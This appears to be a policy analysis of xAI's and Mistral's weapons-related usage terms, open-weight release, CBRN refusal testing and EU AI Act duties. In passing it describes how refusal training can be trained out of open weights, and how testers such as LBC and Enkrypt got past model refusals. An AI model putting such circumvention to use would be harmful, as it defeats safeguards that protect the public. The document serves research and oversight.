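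A model released with open weights keeps its refusal training, but someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing. A developer of open-weight models therefore cannot rely on refusals the way xAI can with Grok.

Mistral also cannot take back copies of the weights that others have downloaded. The Apache licence is irrevocable, and Mistral's official download page, *Pixtral-12B-2409*, still offered the weights in June 2026, six months after the company deprecated the model. If Mistral deleted that page, other people's uploads would remain. A third party had posted one, with Mistral's *Model Card for Pixtral-12B-2409*, by August.

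### Is open release defensible for chemical and biological risk?

Supporters argue first that open weights allow scrutiny. Anyone can test a downloaded copy of Pixtral 12B without Mistral's permission, whatever the company's terms forbid on its platform, and Mistral cannot alter that copy between experiments. Outsiders had no such access to Grok 3, and xAI had changed the product before anyone could try to repeat Ekenstam's results.

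Scrutiny helps less when nobody can fix the problems researchers find. If a researcher discovers that a hosted model explains how to make a nerve agent, the developer can fix it for all users. With an open model, the developer can use the discovery to improve the next release, but the faulty version stays in circulation.

Mistral's own argument is mostly about independence. When it introduced Large 4, its largest model, in October 2026, Mistral wrote that a provider's refusals can block legitimate security research and that losing access to a model during a cyberattack is a risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the company was pitching it to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. A European company or ministry has good reason to want a model that no foreign supplier can switch off.

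This argument is strong for cybersecurity, because defenders often need to do what attackers do, such as reproducing a flaw in order to patch it. It is weaker for chemical weapons. Hospitals need to know how to treat nerve agent poisoning, and inspectors need to recognise the ingredients, but very few defenders need a production method, and those few work in institutions that do not depend on a chatbot. A company could leave hazardous chemistry out of an open model and still give customers nearly all the independence they want.

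The remaining defence is that the information is public and other open models exist. If people can already download a Chinese model of similar ability, Mistral changes little by withholding its own. This is probably true of Pixtral 12B, a small model from 2024 that few people would now choose for difficult chemistry. But every developer can make the same argument about every release, while the best open model keeps improving. The argument also assumes that other models refuse as rarely as Mistral's did, which was not true of the ten models in Enkrypt's later study.

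No one has measured the uplift from any of these models, so neither side can settle the matter with data. The case for caution is stronger for CBRN because a mistaken release would be permanent, while a company that withholds weights for six months to run more tests can still release them afterwards.

### Model cards from Medium 3.5 to Large 4

Mistral Medium 3.5, the successor to Pixtral Large, has 128 billion parameters and merges previously separate models for chat, reasoning and code, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code*. Mistral released it as open weights under a modified version of the permissive MIT licence.

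ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, archived the model card in July 2026. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Use Categories* quotes Mistral as strictly prohibiting, among other things, "use in the development of weapons". The wording is closer to xAI's weapons clause than to Mistral's own, and it does not show whether Mistral tested the model for CBRN risk.

ConductAtlas summarises the card as covering what the model can do, how to get access and what it costs, which does not suggest that the card covers hazard testing in much detail. ConductAtlas also believes that the prohibitions apply to people who run the weights themselves, because the card refers to the usage policy. That is doubtful, because Mistral had excluded open models from the policy in November 2025.

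Responsibility for testing seems to pass from the developer to the companies that use the model. NVIDIA's *mistralai / mistral-medium-3-5-128b*, the page for the copy it hosts, warns that building the model into a product "requires additional testing" with data from the intended use. A bank can test whether the model gives bad advice on loans, but it has no specialists and little reason to test what information the model can provide about pathogens. If the developer does not run that test, probably none of its customers will.

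The card for Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025, may be no fuller. The European Open Source AI Index describes it as containing "primarily inference information", meaning how to run the model. (The index's link for the card leads to a different company's model, so the remark may be a copying error.)

Mistral handled Large 4 more cautiously. It offered the model on its own platform from 6 October 2026 but held back the weights until 29 October. In the meantime, security companies, vetted partners and state authorities attacked a version with reduced moderation. This order makes sense for an open-weight model, because the developer can't fix every copy once the weights are released. Mistral also used those weeks for further training, which raised the model's scores in coding and cyber defence, according to *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large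 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Mistral also reports that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests from three public test sets, compared with 94% for the Chinese model Kimi K3 and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It attributes its model's rate to built-in guardrails. A year earlier, Mistral was telling users that its open models were not tuned for safety, so its approach had changed, at least for hacking.

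The 96.6% figure does not show how the model handles chemical or biological requests, because a model trained to recognise malware may have seen few examples about toxins. Mistral's emphasis on cybersecurity also fits its market, since security companies are among the customers it most wants for Large 4. Mistral may well have run CBRN tests too, but it did not cite them as a reason to trust the model, and it has apparently published no limit comparable to xAI's old maximum of 1 answer in 20.

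Large 4's size gives some protection for now. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, puts the model at about 1.05 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, it needs more than a terabyte of memory, over four times what Pixtral Large needs. Few individuals own a machine with that much memory, so most people will use Large 4 through a hosting company, which can choose to add filters and close accounts.

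### Knowledge and refusal

A model gives a dangerous answer only if it has hazardous knowledge and provides it when asked. Testers measure knowledge and compliance separately. A model with no grasp of chemistry could comply with every request without helping anyone, and a very knowledgeable one could refuse them all, so confusing the two measures can lead to wrong conclusions about a model's danger.

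Raj (2025), in *AVID 2025 R0031*, gives a result of the first kind. Raj tested an open-weight version of Mistral Small with 24 billion parameters, and it correctly answered 77.6% of multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge. The standard error was 1.2 percentage points, which implies roughly 1,200 questions (0.776 × 0.224 / 0.012²). Only the biology section of the test, with 1,273 questions, is about that long, so the score almost certainly concerns biology.

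A model that runs on one powerful desktop computer therefore came close to GPT-4's score on what appear to be the same questions. But choosing the right answer from four is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory procedure, and Raj's test did not measure whether the model would refuse to give such guidance.

Mistral's models have consistently done poorly on refusal tests, though most of the tests are old or general. Enkrypt's CBRN test of Mistral Small dates from 2025, and Appen's tests did not cover CBRN. As of February 2026, 0DIN's *Mistral Large*, an entry on a scoreboard of AI vulnerabilities, gave a 72.5% risk rating to a model from July 2024, also without a separate CBRN result.

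The 2025 results for Mistral Small are more worrying together than separately, because they show a family of small models that knew a fair amount of hazardous biology and rarely declined to discuss it. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of Large 4's CBRN knowledge or refusals in the weeks since its release. The model's weights are public, so any qualified laboratory could run one.

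### What the EU code asks of both companies

European law may already require Mistral to run such tests itself. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". According to the American research centre CSET, this group currently covers models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, including Grok 3. A company can show that it meets these duties by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The European Commission notes that the code's safety chapter applies to only a small number of companies.

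*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory of its safety chapter to assess four risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The CBRN assessment focuses on uplift. A signatory must define levels of risk in advance, test the model against them, and go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin of safety. It must also report its reasoning to the Commission's AI Office.

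Mistral's safeguards must withstand attack and suit the way it releases the model. This is difficult with open weights, because Mistral has to assume that some users will train the refusals away. It could remove hazardous material from the training data, or show that the model adds little danger even without refusals. Otherwise, it would have to withhold the weights.

Mistral signed the whole code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected publicly to the rest, particularly the part on copyright. The two companies have therefore made the same commitments on CBRN risk.

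Large 4 very probably falls under them. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell processors. At a plausible sustained rate of 10^15 operations a second each, the cluster would pass 10^25 operations in about 30 days (10^25 / (3,800 × 10^15) ≈ 2.6 million seconds), and training a model of this size usually takes longer.

Pixtral 12B, with 12 billion parameters, would reach the threshold only after training on about 139 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, far more than developers were using in 2024. This assumes the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The safety chapter would therefore not cover Pixtral 12B, one of the two models in Enkrypt's report, unless the Commission singled it out. The threshold is meant to catch the most capable models, and a small model is less likely to give expert help, but anyone can run a model like Pixtral 12B at home.

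The code does not guarantee that the public will see any results. Signatories send their full reports to the AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. Mistral could have tested Large 4 thoroughly for CBRN risk and reported the results to the AI Office without the public knowing.

Mistral has written some of these duties into its contracts. Under the *Additional Terms*, it may withdraw a systemic-risk model from customers if the risk becomes unacceptable. Customers must tell Mistral about a serious incident within 48 hours, and must not report one involving a Mistral product to the authorities themselves unless the law requires it. The deadline is useful, but the restriction means regulators will usually hear Mistral's account first. People who download the weights under an open licence haven't signed this contract and don't have to tell anyone about an incident.

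Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, and order its developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models on the market before August 2025, including Grok 3 and both Pixtrals, developers have until August 2027 to comply with whatever duties apply.

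An order to withdraw Grok would work within hours, because SpaceXAI could switch the model off. If Mistral were ordered to recall Large 4, it would have to shut down its hosted version and take down the official download, and the Commission could also fine it for releasing the weights. But people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model.

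## How the two companies' usage terms changed between 2025 and late 2026

xAI kept its weapons clause word for word from January 2025 to August 2026. Mistral kept its own from February to November 2025 and has probably kept it since. Both companies rewrote a good deal of the surrounding text. xAI added many rules about how people may use Grok, including a ban on jailbreaking, while Mistral listed the places where its usage policy does not apply.

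### xAI's policies of January 2025 and August 2026

In the policy that took effect on 14 August 2026, the company calls itself SpaceXSI, short for SpaceX Super Intelligence. The table compares this policy with the xAI policy in force when users complained about Grok 3.

| Subject | 2 January 2025 | 14 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" | Same words |
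| Terrorism | No mention | No "pro-terrorist activities" |
| Attacks on safeguards | No circumventing safeguards | Same rule, plus no jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection |
| Who may test safeguards | Official red teams and people with an "official blessing" | Official red teams and people with "official written consent" |
| Images of real people | No pornographic likenesses | Also no undressing people or showing them in an intimate context |
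| Scope | Anyone using the service | Same words |

SpaceXSI did not add radiological or nuclear weapons by name, and people who ask for dangerous instructions out of curiosity can still argue that they have not developed anything. But they are now more likely to break a different rule, because SpaceXSI bans jailbreaking, adversarial prompting and prompt injection without defining them. Adversarial prompting usually means writing requests to make a model misbehave, and prompt injection means hiding instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page.

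The terrorism wording extends a rule against critically harming human life or promoting such harm. It overlaps with the weapons clause when someone plans a chemical attack for a terrorist group, but it also covers propaganda that involves no weapon. SpaceXSI prints the rule about human life twice. Only the first copy, in a long list of illegal and abusive activities, includes the terrorism wording. The second copy is just above the weapons clause. The rule against taking unauthorised actions on behalf of others also appears twice.

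### Where xAI's new rules came from

The repetitions probably come from xAI's consumer terms, a separate contract that used to have its own list of forbidden activities. Diffchecker's *xAI Terms of Service Diff* compares the consumer terms of 2 January 2025 with those of 14 February, and neither list mentions terrorism. xAI had added "pro-terrorist activities" by the terms of 9 June 2025. The phrase was in one of the company's contracts a year before the earliest usage policy that might have contained it.

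xAI next revised the consumer terms in the autumn of 2025. Visualping's *xAI Adds Grokipedia, Tightens Legal Protections in New Terms* dates its detection of that update to 5 November and describes a new product, the encyclopaedia Grokipedia, and changes to where and how soon users can sue. In April 2026 xAI still had nearly the same list of forbidden activities in the consumer terms. By 27 October SpaceXSI had removed it and simply told consumers to follow the usage policy.

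The usage policy of August 2026 contains an expanded list under the same three headings: damage to the service, abusive activity, and breaking laws or regulations. xAI seems to have moved the list from its consumer terms to the usage policy and kept the old entries, including the weapons clause, in the same places in the list. The consumer terms bind only individuals, so the move extended the list to developers and businesses, which the usage policy also covers. xAI's enterprise agreement requires compliance with the policy.

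The ban on jailbreaking is harder to date, because it was not in the consumer terms of April 2026. The first usage policy after January 2025 with a known date is from 26 June 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Export Control Laws Must Be Followed* (2026), which records one clause of it. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Nudifying Real Persons* (2026) shows that the ban on nudifying real people was already in the text ConductAtlas captured on 12 July.

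The jailbreaking ban was probably also in place by June 2026. The January 2025 policy had only about a dozen entries, while ConductAtlas' *xAI Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) counts 36 provisions in the July capture. xAI must have adopted the longer list by June, and the August text includes the jailbreaking ban in that list. xAI could have added the ban at any point in the almost 18 months between the two dated versions.

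The usage policy's text may have changed after its August effective date. The policy uses the name "SpaceXSI", but the company was still publishing as SpaceXAI in August and September, and ConductAtlas (2026) records the name change in consumer terms dated 12 October. The company probably added the new name to the policy later without changing the effective date. The name change is harmless, but it shows that an unchanged date does not guarantee unchanged text.

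### Mistral's versions

Mistral's weapons clause had fewer visible changes over the same period. The French policy of February 2025 and the English one of 28 November 2025 both forbid users from generating content related to activities with a high risk of physical harm, and both give the same examples.

| Subject | 6 February 2025 | 28 November 2025 | April to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Weapons development, military and warfare" (in French) | Same | No recorded change |
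| Scope | Services on Mistral's platform | The same, with three exclusions | "Vibe" replaces "Le Chat" as an example |
| Bypassing filters | Ban in the general terms only | No ban in the usage policy | Ban in the usage policy |
| Reporting a violation | Help centre or email | Same | Web form from June |

The evidence about the weapons clause in 2026 is indirect. ConductAtlas' *Mistral AI Usage Policy* (2026) describes an edit on 6 May that corrected one spelling mistake. A second ConductAtlas record with the same title and year lists three sentences changed on 11 June. Mistral renamed Le Chat to Vibe, directed people reporting violations to a web form, and replaced a promise to investigate promptly with one to "take the necessary measures as soon as possible". The same record mentions a reorganisation in September that added navigation links.

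ConductAtlas interprets the new promise as a looser standard. The new wording may only be a better translation, because Mistral AI had already used the equivalent words in its French policy of February 2025.

None of these edits concerns weapons. However, Mistral made at least one substantial change between the end of November 2025 and the end of April 2026, a period with no published comparison, so the weapons clause could have changed then. It probably didn't, since Mistral still used the clause's wording in its guidance for customers who build their own filters, although that guidance is separate from the policy.

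The substantial change was the rule against bypassing filters, which Mistral must have added between 28 November 2025 and 29 April 2026. ConductAtlas' *Security Violations and Circumvention Prohibition* quotes the rule as it stood after the June edit: users may not create malware, exploit vulnerabilities or "try to circumvent security protections and AI safety filters". The May and June edits did not change that passage, so the rule was already in the version ConductAtlas captured on 29 April 2026. It was not in the policy of 28 November 2025.

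Mistral's general terms had already forbidden customers on its own platform from bypassing moderation or running vulnerability tests since February 2025. Mistral repeated the ban in its usage policy, explicitly mentioning AI safety filters and extending the ban to attacks on third parties.

### The scope clause and the two Pixtral models

In November 2025 Mistral AI added three exclusions to the scope clause of its usage policy. The policy does not apply to products on a customer's own infrastructure, products on a partner's infrastructure, or Mistral's open-source models. Using a Mistral model in any of these ways does not count as agreeing to the weapons clause.

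In its tests, Enkrypt accessed the two Pixtral models by different routes. It used Pixtral-12B on Mistral's platform, where the usage policy applied both in February 2025 and after November. On a literal reading, Enkrypt broke the weapons clause in either version of the policy by generating content about weapons there. Neither version has an exception for research.

Enkrypt used Pixtral-Large on Amazon Bedrock, a partner's infrastructure. The weapons clause has plainly not applied there since November 2025. It very probably didn't apply in May 2025 either, because the old scope clause covered only services on Mistral's platform, and Mistral's older cloud contract excluded the platform terms. The new wording made an existing gap explicit. If Enkrypt had downloaded Pixtral-12B and run it privately, the clause would not have applied under either version.

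Mistral AI's *Partner-served deployment terms* (2026), in force from 28 May, govern its models on services such as Bedrock. The terms don't mention weapons, but they require customers to obey the law and not to use the products in a way that violates "any of our policies".

That phrase probably doesn't bring the usage policy back, because a customer on Bedrock can hardly violate a policy that, by its own terms, does not apply to Bedrock. Mistral also requires customers to follow the usage policy in one part of the partner terms, on models that produce audio, which would be unnecessary if the general phrase already covered the policy. A court could still decide that Mistral meant all its prohibitions to apply, but courts usually resolve doubts about a standard contract against the company that wrote it.

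Customers who use a Mistral voice model on Bedrock have agreed to a policy that forbids weapons content, but those who use Pixtral-Large there probably have not. Mistral presumably wrote the audio clause with voice cloning and fraud in mind.

On 25 March, Mistral AI (2026) issued terms for products that run on a customer's own machines, and these follow the same pattern. They contain no weapons rule and mention the usage policy only for audio. They supplement a main agreement with each customer, which may have stricter rules. Mistral can audit these customers, but the audits are mainly useful for checking payment and finding unauthorised copies. One sentence in the published text is still in square brackets, apparently left over from drafting, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the exact wording.

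A person who develops a chemical weapon with Pixtral-Large on Bedrock would still break the law almost everywhere, and so would breach the partner terms. Mistral could suspend access for that breach, or because the use "could cause risk or harm" to anyone. AWS could also act under its own contract with the customer. The exclusion removes Mistral's broad rule against generating any weapons content, which would have covered a customer whose questions were alarming but lawful.

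Mistral had ordinary commercial reasons for the exclusions. It cannot see what customers do on other companies' computers, so a rule covering that use is of limited value. Its policy also forbids content related to operating energy, transport and water systems, which is a problem if it wants to sell AI to a power station. Excluding the customer's own servers removes that problem. But Mistral could have kept a short ban on CBRN weapons for every customer and limited the exclusions to its other rules. A power station would have had no reason to object to that ban.

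xAI took the opposite approach with businesses, since its enterprise agreement binds them to the whole usage policy. Its own gap is the social network X. In the terms of October 2026, SpaceXSI still excludes people who use Grok there and refers them to X's terms.

### "Military and warfare"

The exclusions are also relevant to Mistral's contracts with armed forces, which SpaceWar reported in May 2026. Those contracts seem to conflict with the words "military and warfare" in the weapons clause.

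If those forces run the models on their own computers, the scope clause reconciles the two, because the usage policy and its ban on "military and warfare" uses do not apply there. Armed forces with secrets to protect have good reason to work this way. The policy still covers Vibe and Mistral's developer platform, so if soldiers use either one, Mistral would still need a private agreement or a narrow reading of the ban.

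The scope clause probably has the most practical effect, but it permits military customers too broadly. It lifts the ban for an army's logistics office and also for any private company with a server. A written exception for lawful defence work would have been narrower and kept the ban on weapons development for everyone else.

### What the new rules mean for outside testers

Both companies now forbid, in their usage policies, the kind of testing that exposed problems in their models. In 2025 a direct question to Grok about chemical weapons did not break xAI's rule on safeguards. Under the policy of August 2026 it may count as "adversarial prompting", if that term includes a plain question asked to see whether Grok will fail. LBC's investigation would fit the term more clearly, because Grok tried to change the subject and LBC found a way around that. (It may have breached the January 2025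 rule for the same reason.)

X's terms also restrict testers who use Grok on X. CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone* reports that the terms in force from 15 January 2026 count jailbreaking and prompt injection as misuse.

Whether the terms allow safety testing of Mistral's models again depends on how the customer accesses them. Enkrypt's tests of Pixtral-12B were already contrary to the platform terms in May 2025. On Bedrock, the older cloud contract forbade customers to circumvent a model's intended limitations, and the 2026 partner terms also explicitly ban vulnerability testing. Bedrock customers are therefore expressly prohibited from testing whether Pixtral-Large's safeguards can be broken, although nothing in their contract expressly prohibits asking it about weapons.

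Other developers have similar rules. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October, bar "unsolicited safety testing". ConductAtlas classes Mistral's prohibition as rare, found on two of 352 platforms, but that count must depend on a narrow definition, and many of the platforms belong to companies that sell no AI.

The companies have some good reasons for these bans. A request from a researcher looks the same as one from an attacker, so a company that tolerates all testing has trouble closing the account of someone who claims to be a tester. People also copy published attacks. A tester working with CBRN content might also obtain something hazardous and store it carelessly. A company may want to know who is doing this work and agree with them in advance on what happens to the results.

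Written consent also helps testers. A "blessing" might have been a friendly message from an employee on X, which the company could later disown, but a letter is clear proof of permission. However, SpaceXSI does not explain in the policy how to ask for consent, who decides or how long it takes. It gives an email address for reporting violations, but a tester who writes there about work done without consent may be reporting their own violation. It is also unclear whether consent covers jailbreaking, because the exception is attached to the separate rule on safeguards. The exception presumably covers jailbreaking too, since it would make little sense to approve a red team and then punish it for adversarial prompts.

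Researchers object that companies get to choose who examines their safeguards. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) points out that breaking a usage policy also breaks the terms of service, which a company can punish by closing accounts or going to court. The paper argues for a safe harbour, a public commitment not to punish good-faith research. Researchers would still have to follow disclosure rules and avoid causing harm, but would not need permission first.

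Klyman notes that many developers say part of their training is meant to make models less likely to produce what their usage policies forbid, and that the risks Meta listed for Llama 2 matched that model's policy. The only way to find out whether this training worked is to ask for forbidden things, so a strict ban also prevents outsiders from checking one of the main things developers use the policy for.

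The objection is strong in these two cases. xAI's own refusal tests gave failure rates close to zero, while LBC got answers about four agents within minutes. Mistral published no CBRN results to compare with Enkrypt's. Without uninvited testers, the public would know very little about either company's weapons safeguards. A clause about adversarial prompting will not deter someone planning an attack, so the ban mostly affects people who care about keeping their accounts.

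A full exemption would be unwise for chemical and biological content, because a person could collect dangerous instructions and call it research. A limited one could require testers to redact hazardous details and share their results with the developer before publishing, as Enkrypt did with its later CBRN study. Neither xAI nor Mistral is reported to have taken action against Ekenstam, Enkrypt or LBC, but a researcher deciding whether to start a project cannot count on the same restraint.

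### Did either company edit its terms in response to a report?

The evidence that xAI and Mistral edited their terms in response to the reports is weak. It would be good if a company had said so, if it had changed its terms within days or weeks of a report, or if the new wording addressed the fault that the report described, but the edits offer little support on any of these points.

Neither company is known to have announced any of these edits as a response to a report about weapons. xAI writes in its usage policy that its rules will evolve "based on what we learn over time", but that sentence was already there in January 2025. Mistral's February 2025 terms list safety, new features and changes in the law among the possible reasons for future updates. Both statements are too general to explain a particular edit.

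Between 14 February and 9 June 2025, xAI added "pro-terrorist activities" to its consumer terms. This edit is the closest in time to the Grok 3 complaints, which fall within the same period. A worry about chemical weapons could lead a lawyer to think of terrorism, so a connection is possible, but the evidence for it is weak. xAI added nothing about weapons, instructions or dangerous knowledge, and it also tightened its rules on copying and reselling its service in that period. Terrorism is a common entry in lists of prohibited uses, and Mistral's policy already included it in February 2025.

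The first known revision of the usage policy came on 26 June 2026, sixteen months after the Grok 3 complaints and about five months after LBC's report. The ban on jailbreaking could be a reaction to that report, or xAI may have taken the idea from X. X had a similar ban in force by 15 January, which it must have drafted earlier, and the two companies were by then under common ownership.

A scandal over sexualised images made with Grok explains some of the new wording much better than the reports of chemical and biological outputs do. Bloomberg Law's *Grok Makes Sexual Images of Kids as Users Test AI Guardrails* (2026) reported on 2 January that Grok had produced sexualised images of minors on X, in apparent breach of xAI's usage policy. Open Terms Archive's *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* describes reports since December 2025 of such images of women and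 girls, and says Ofcom's investigation began on 12 January. By June, xAI's policy forbade users to undress real people or alter their likeness to show them in an intimate context. This ban closely matches what people had been doing with Grok, though xAI is not known to have explained the edit.

The comparison with weapons is useful but not quite fair, because xAI's old policy already named chemical weapons, while it covered undressing people only through general rules on pornographic likenesses and privacy. xAI could therefore add a specific rule about undressing. A company that took the Grok 3 complaints seriously could reasonably have concluded that the model was at fault and left the weapons clause unchanged.

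Mistral revised its usage policy in November 2025, nearly seven months after Enkrypt's report. The revision excluded models run on partners' infrastructure, which is where Enkrypt had tested Pixtral-Large. This overlap is weak evidence that the report prompted the change, because the older cloud contract already kept the platform terms from applying to those customers. The new exclusions also cover models on customers' own servers and open models that people download, and Enkrypt tested neither model in those ways. The report may have drawn the attention of Mistral's lawyers to the gap, but if so, they chose to confirm it, which is hard to describe as a safety measure.

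The date suggests a general overhaul instead. On the same day, Mistral's new terms on companies' duties under AI laws took effect, and Mistral updated the product names in its usage policy. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act had required developers of general-purpose models to record their usage policies in their technical documentation, with exemptions for some open models. That requirement would have been a good reason to state precisely which products the policy covers.

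The later rule on safety filters came between seven and twelve months after Enkrypt's report and concerns the same subject, since Enkrypt's prompts were designed to get past refusals. But Mistral's general terms had already forbidden this three months before the report, and the new passage starts with malware and attacks on other people's systems, which suggests a concern with hacking.

SpaceXSI's overhaul looks similar. ConductAtlas dates both the usage policy and the enterprise terms to 14 August 2026, two days after the launch of Grok 4.6. The company had also changed owners and was adding features that let Grok send messages or change files on a user's behalf. The new rules include bans on removing watermarks, forging documents and breaking export laws. California's law on frontier AI, which prompted xAI to reissue its risk framework in December 2025, is a less likely cause because it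 covers a company's own protocols for catastrophic risk, not its rules for users.
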